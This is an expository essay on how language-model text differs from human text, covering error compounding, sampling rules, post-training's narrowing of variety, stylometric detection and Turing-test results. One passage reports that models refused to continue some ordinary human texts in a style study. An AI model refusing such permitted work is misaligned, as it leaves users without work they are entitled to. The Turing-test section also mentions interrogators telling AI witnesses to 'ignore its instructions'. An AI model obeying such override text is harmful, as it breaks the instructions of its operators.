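The evidence that people and models produce words by a shared process is limited to a few similarities. People and some models choose an article to suit a noun that comes later, and both can plan a rhyme in advance. But speakers start from a message and retrieve a word's grammar before its sound, and writers can delete what they have written, while a base model writing without notes does none of these things.

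Slips of the tongue could allow a more direct comparison between people and transformers than fluent text does. In one recorded slip, *a maniac for weekends* became *a weekend for maniacs*, with the nouns exchanged but the plural ending still on the last word. Researchers can't cause such an exchange in a speaker's plan halfway through a sentence, but they can in a model, by swapping the features for two planned nouns. If the model works like Garrett's speakers, it should then exchange whole words across phrases and leave grammatical endings in place.

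## Checking whether longer generated text matches human text

A model's probabilities for a single word can be so close to the true ones that no experiment would detect the difference. In a longer text, the model makes this small error at every token, and the errors may add up to enough to distinguish its text from human text.

### How small gaps add up

The chain rule applies to the source of human text as well as to the model, so the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities in both cases. The logarithm of the ratio between the two products is a sum with one term per token. Averaging it over texts from the source gives

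$$D(\text{source}\,\|\,\text{model})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,[D_t],$$

where $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at position $t$. A gap of 0.01 bits per token therefore becomes 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. Suppose a judge knew both distributions and had to decide whether a person or the model wrote a certain text. If a person wrote it, it would typically be $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as probable under the source as under the model. With nothing else to go on, the judge could bet on the person at odds of about 1,000 to 1.

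No real judge can do this, because nobody knows the source's probabilities. Estimates of the entropy of English are uncertain by far more than 0.01 bits per token. Human judges rely on intuition about what people would write, and in the token-guessing game people predicted worse than even small models. A second language model could act as judge, but it has errors too.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of what a reader would notice. Imagine a source that chooses at every token between two equally suitable words, such as *began* and *started*. One model splits its probability evenly between the two but leaves 0.7% for words that make no sense. Another never writes nonsense but picks the first word 56% of the time. Both lose about 0.01 bits per token on human text. The first model puts about seven nonsense words into every 1,000 tokens, and only one in a thousand texts of that length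 has none. No reader would see anything wrong with the second model's texts. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that proving generated text moves away from the training distribution does not show that it stops being coherent and true.

Researchers can check a model's probabilities directly if the text comes from an artificial source whose probabilities they know. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) uses this method and finds larger errors on rarer sentences. Long sentences tend to be rare, so the researchers multiplied the average error per token by the sentence length and compared the result with the observed error. A higher observed error would mean that the model has some difficulty with long sentences beyond the usual small errors adding up over more tokens.

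### Does one mistake ruin the rest?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models are bound to fail on long answers because errors accumulate. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of Japanese notes, reproduces the thread where he made this argument. If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. When $e$ is 1%, an answer of 500 tokens has a 0.7% chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that training can reduce $e$ but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that don't generate text token by token.

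The size of $e$ depends on what counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that an output falls within a chosen tolerance of a reference answer. An enormous number of different reports of a sports match would be acceptable, so few word choices rule out an acceptable report, whereas a sum has only one right answer. The paper also describes exposure bias, in which the model makes an error and then predicts every later token from a context that contains it. If exposure bias matters, the chance of an error can't be the same at every token.

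LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that the independence of errors is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself and drift back towards the truth.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) directly tested whether a model's errors are independent by examining how models predict the last digit of a long multiplication. That digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so the digits in the middle of the answer should not affect it. But the models were more accurate and more confident when the earlier digits in their context were right. Their errors were therefore not independent, because one error made the next more likely, not because the models corrected themselves.

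When errors cluster, more answers can be entirely correct at the same average error rate. If each token in a 500-token answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, answers average five errors and almost none are error-free. If one answer in ten contains a run of 50 wrong tokens and the rest contain none, the average is still five, but 90% of the answers are entirely correct.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors are also unevenly spread over the tokens. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and it proposes

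$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens. With 45 key tokens out of 500, an error rate of 1% on those and none on the others, 64% of answers survive. But this assumes far fewer errors than LeCun did. If the average over all tokens stays at 1%, the rate on the key tokens must be 11%, and only 0.5% of answers survive, slightly fewer than before. Unevenness alone doesn't answer the argument.

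If a model can recover from errors, its chance of being on track need not keep falling as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems where a separate program checks the model's work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each token of getting back on track. It then has a 91% chance of being on track after 500 tokens, and the same chance after 5,000. The mistakes remain in the text, but this hardly matters if they are in a draft and the user needs only the final answer.

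Today's best systems write long pieces of research mathematics. Under LeCun's formula, a model that gets a 10,000-token argument right half the time can average no more than one fatal error per about 14,000 tokens. Success on long answers alone doesn't show whether a model makes that few errors or makes more and recovers from them. Researchers could test this by inserting errors into a model's draft and counting how often it detects them. The multiplication experiment was similar and found that wrong digits made the results worse, but it tested models from 2023, such as Mistral-7B, that gave their answers without checking them.

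### Why the most probable text looks wrong

Generated text also depends on how a program draws from the model's probabilities. Temperature, written $\tau$, is the most common setting. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. The table shows both for the context *the cat sat on the*.

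| Rule | *mat* | *sofa* | *moon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the model fits the source perfectly, every rule except the first makes its text less like the source's. But such a rule can improve the text of a real model, which puts some probability on words that nobody would write because this raises the loss only slightly. Suppose a model gives the three words 0.57, 0.285 and 0.095 and spreads the remaining 5% over nonsense. Nucleus sampling with the same threshold then keeps only the three words and restores their probabilities to exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

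The repair creates a problem for longer texts. If the rule excludes 5% of the words that people would have chosen at each point, only 0.6% of 100-token human passages contain no excluded word. The program could never produce the other 99.4%.

Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in 2019, after observing that programs that search for the most probable text produce bad text. The most probable sequence can be very different from a typical one. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with a total surprisal of 737 bits, while a typical sequence has about 600 heads and a total surprisal of 971 bits. Human text resembles the typical sequence because it regularly contains words that were not the most likely choice.

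Searching for the most probable text with a language model often produces repetition. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) reprints a model's continuation of a news story about English-speaking unicorns. The model used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once (here, 32). After a plausible start, the continuation repeats the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. Each repetition probably makes the next one more likely, because the context now contains a pattern to copy.

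The sampling rule can change the result of a comparison with human writing. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), GPT-3.5 continued human texts very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0. Anyone who reports that a model writes unlike people should therefore say how they sampled from it.

### What post-training aims at

Sampling rules leave the model's parameters alone, while post-training changes what the parameters are supposed to approximate. Training with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model has an ideal result that we can write down. Let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability for a complete reply $y$ to some prompt, $r(y)$ the reward for that reply, and $\pi(y)$ the new model's probability. Training tries to maximise

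$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence in the reverse direction. Now define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

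If two replies are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by one unit, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a probability of 73% and the other 27%. A $\beta$ of 0.1 favors the higher-reward reply by about 22,000 to 1, so the other almost never appears, even though people write both equally often.

Even a slight preference can reduce variety in this way. Suppose people who rate replies prefer familiar wording, so that the reward is the logarithm of the base model's probability. With a $\beta$ of 1, the ideal policy squares the base model's probabilities and rescales them. For one-word replies about the cat, that gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Real rewards also depend on whether a reply is helpful or correct, and real training doesn't fully reach the ideal policy. Still, if a post-trained model writes less varied text than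 people do, its training objective may have favored that.

### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of base and post-trained models here. The researchers started with 12,000 human texts, including podcast transcripts, fiction, news and academic articles. They gave six models the first 500 or so words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared each result with the human author's next 500 words. They discarded texts that at least one model had refused to continue or had answered unusably, which left 8,290. They measured 66 features of each passage, such as the rate of passive verbs and the average word length.

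GPT-4o used present participial clauses, like the one in *Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring*, 5.3 times as often as people. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as *development*, 2.1 times as often, but passive verbs without a named agent only about half as often. It used the word *tapestry* 155 times as often as people, and in 23% of its texts. The post-trained versions of Llama 3 also had a dense, noun-heavy style, while the base versions used most features at rates close to people's. Since each pair of Llama models has the same pretraining, further training must have produced most of the difference. The 70-billion-parameter models wrote in much the same style as those with 8 billion.

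Using only the 66 features, a program that chose between people and the six models identified the source of a text correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It mostly confused models with larger or smaller versions of themselves, and it mistook only 4.2% of the machine texts for human. When distinguishing people from a single model, it was typically between 93% and 98% accurate. For the base Llama models, a simpler program that only added up the evidence from each feature was about 75% accurate.

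A small gap at each word is enough for such accuracy. A judge who is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text needs a total divergence of at least 3.8 bits. Over a 500-word text, that minimum averages less than 0.01 bits per word. The true divergence may be much larger, because the 66 features leave out nearly everything about a text's meaning. The programs' accuracy also depended on the kind of text. When Reinhart and colleagues tried them on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, those trained on base Llama texts did no better than guessing.

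*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human text best overall. The oldest base model in the test, davinci-002, also did very well. The paper suggests that this was partly because it was the last one trained on text with no machine-written material, but a newer model did better, so such training text can't be essential. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarises the benchmark, adds that the models matched English better than Czech and that they do not share a single machine style.

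Post-trained models shift text toward their own style even when they edit other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who revised essay drafts usually changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%, while three models increased adjectives by 57% to 90% and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. When instructed to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

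Base models do not match people perfectly either. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* tested six models without instruction tuning and found that their sentence lengths varied less than those of human journalists. Base models also sometimes repeat themselves. The smaller base Llama in Reinhart and colleagues' study wrote the name Deborah 308 times in one document.

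### Passing as one person

A statistical program can detect that a text has too many participles, but people in conversation pay attention to other things. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages. Some models received only a short instruction to appear human, while others were also given the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a second round, 205 online workers had 15 minutes per game.

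The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
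| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

By the usual standard, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Llama passed when they had the persona, because interrogators could not pick out the real person more often than chance. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing. But a judge who knew about GPT-4.5's results could have reversed every verdict and been right 73% of the time across both groups. So the conversations contained evidence of which participant was human, and the interrogators misread it. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others. That is true of individuals, but a person chosen at random would win half the games against another person chosen at random.

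They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Interrogators relied mostly on small talk and on questions about feelings and opinions, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Their verdicts were more accurate when they took a lack of knowledge as a sign of a human. They were also more accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although the people who tried this may have been better interrogators anyway. The conversations were also short, and with a gap of 0.01 bits per token, even an ideal judge would get only one bit of evidence from 100 tokens, or odds of 2 to 1.

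Generated text can seem authentic without matching the style of human text. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* with machine imitations. People rated the imitations as more authentic, but the real speakers used phrases such as *I think* far more often. Some of the real answers also had unusually many connecting words such as *because*, a pattern missing from the imitations.

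Imitating a particular writer seems to be harder for language models than passing as human. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of individual authors, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster on a map of writing styles. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and two other models were further from the human reviews than the remaining two. Such maps reduce many measurements to two dimensions, so the distances are only a rough guide to how much the styles differ.

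### Reproducing a population

A machine that passes as one person may still fail to represent people in general. Suppose one person in ten writes like the shy young character in the Turing test, and a model always does. After one conversation in that style, a judge who knows these figures and started at even odds should put the odds at 10 to 1 that the witness is the model. After three such conversations, either all with the model or all with different people, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1, although any one of the conversations could easily have come from a person.

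*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) therefore proposed a different test, in which a model has to simulate a representative sample of participants in a psychological study. The models reproduced known findings about sharing money, obeying an experimenter and reading garden-path sentences. They failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, which depends on many people making different wrong guesses. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, simulated people whose guesses were far too accurate.

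Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, looked at variety directly. They used recordings of 106 people who had one minute to name words beginning with F. They asked 34 models, in 45 configurations, to play each of these people in a separate session. Each prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct answers. The table shows some of the results. Each group produced about 1,790 words in total.

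| Group of 106 | Different words | Words named by only one member |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 62 | 8 |

Any single list from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would look unremarkable. It had the right length and, like people's lists, favoured words such as common ones learned early in life. The difference was visible only across the whole set of lists, where word frequencies fell off too steeply. According to the fitted curves, Claude's most popular word was about 240 times as frequent as its hundredth, compared with about 60 times for people.

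Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet named fewer than half as many different words as its predecessor, 3.7, and letting Claude models reason first lowered the number further. More reasoning raised it for GPT-5.2, from 139 to 158. Qiu and colleagues also created 1,000 mixed groups, choosing a model at random for each simulated person. These groups produced 179 different words on average, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did alone, because the models' vocabularies overlapped. For any two models, about three quarters of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. The study covers one letter, one language and one prompt. All the models were post-trained, so the results don't show whether base models would do better.

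*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that human writers differed more from each other than any of them differed from a language model, as if the models were an average writer. Pretraining aims for a model whose texts differ from each other as much as people's do, not one that writes every text in a middling style. For example, an ideal base model would match the mix of British and American spellings across many texts, but use one or the other consistently within each text.

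A model can use many different words in each story and still use the same ones in the next. In one group of texts that *Human vs. LLM Creativity* examined, the models scored 191 on a measure of varied vocabulary within a text, and people scored 97.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers most consistently blame post-training for the loss of variety, though sampling rules and the composition of training batches also contribute. To find the stage responsible, *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared fiction from four versions of one model family: the base model and the versions after training on examples, on preferences and with checkable rewards. It found that post-training reduced the variation in theme, emotion and style. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly traced three versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found that the loss was in the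 models' parameters and did not come from writing out reasoning before an answer.

More training can also restore some variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared essay feedback and mathematics problems written by teachers with those written by models. Asking the models for varied answers mostly changed the vocabulary, and the leading models' outputs still shared much more wording with one another than the teachers' did, 66% more on one measure. Further training on human examples made smaller models' outputs less alike, but too many of the resulting comments contained questions, 41.5% compared with 27% in the training data.

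Some of the variety that post-training removes is unwanted, such as wrong answers. The Olmo study measures how much of the loss comes from dropping wrong answers and how much from narrowing among correct ones, and finds that the split depends on the task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites evidence that different models' outputs grew more alike between 2023 and 2026, but also a 2025 finding that variety can fall overall without falling among good answers. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs, three of which work, and a post-trained model writes five, all of which work. The post-trained model gives a programmer more working programs to choose from, but a researcher simulating a class of beginners would also need the seven that failed.
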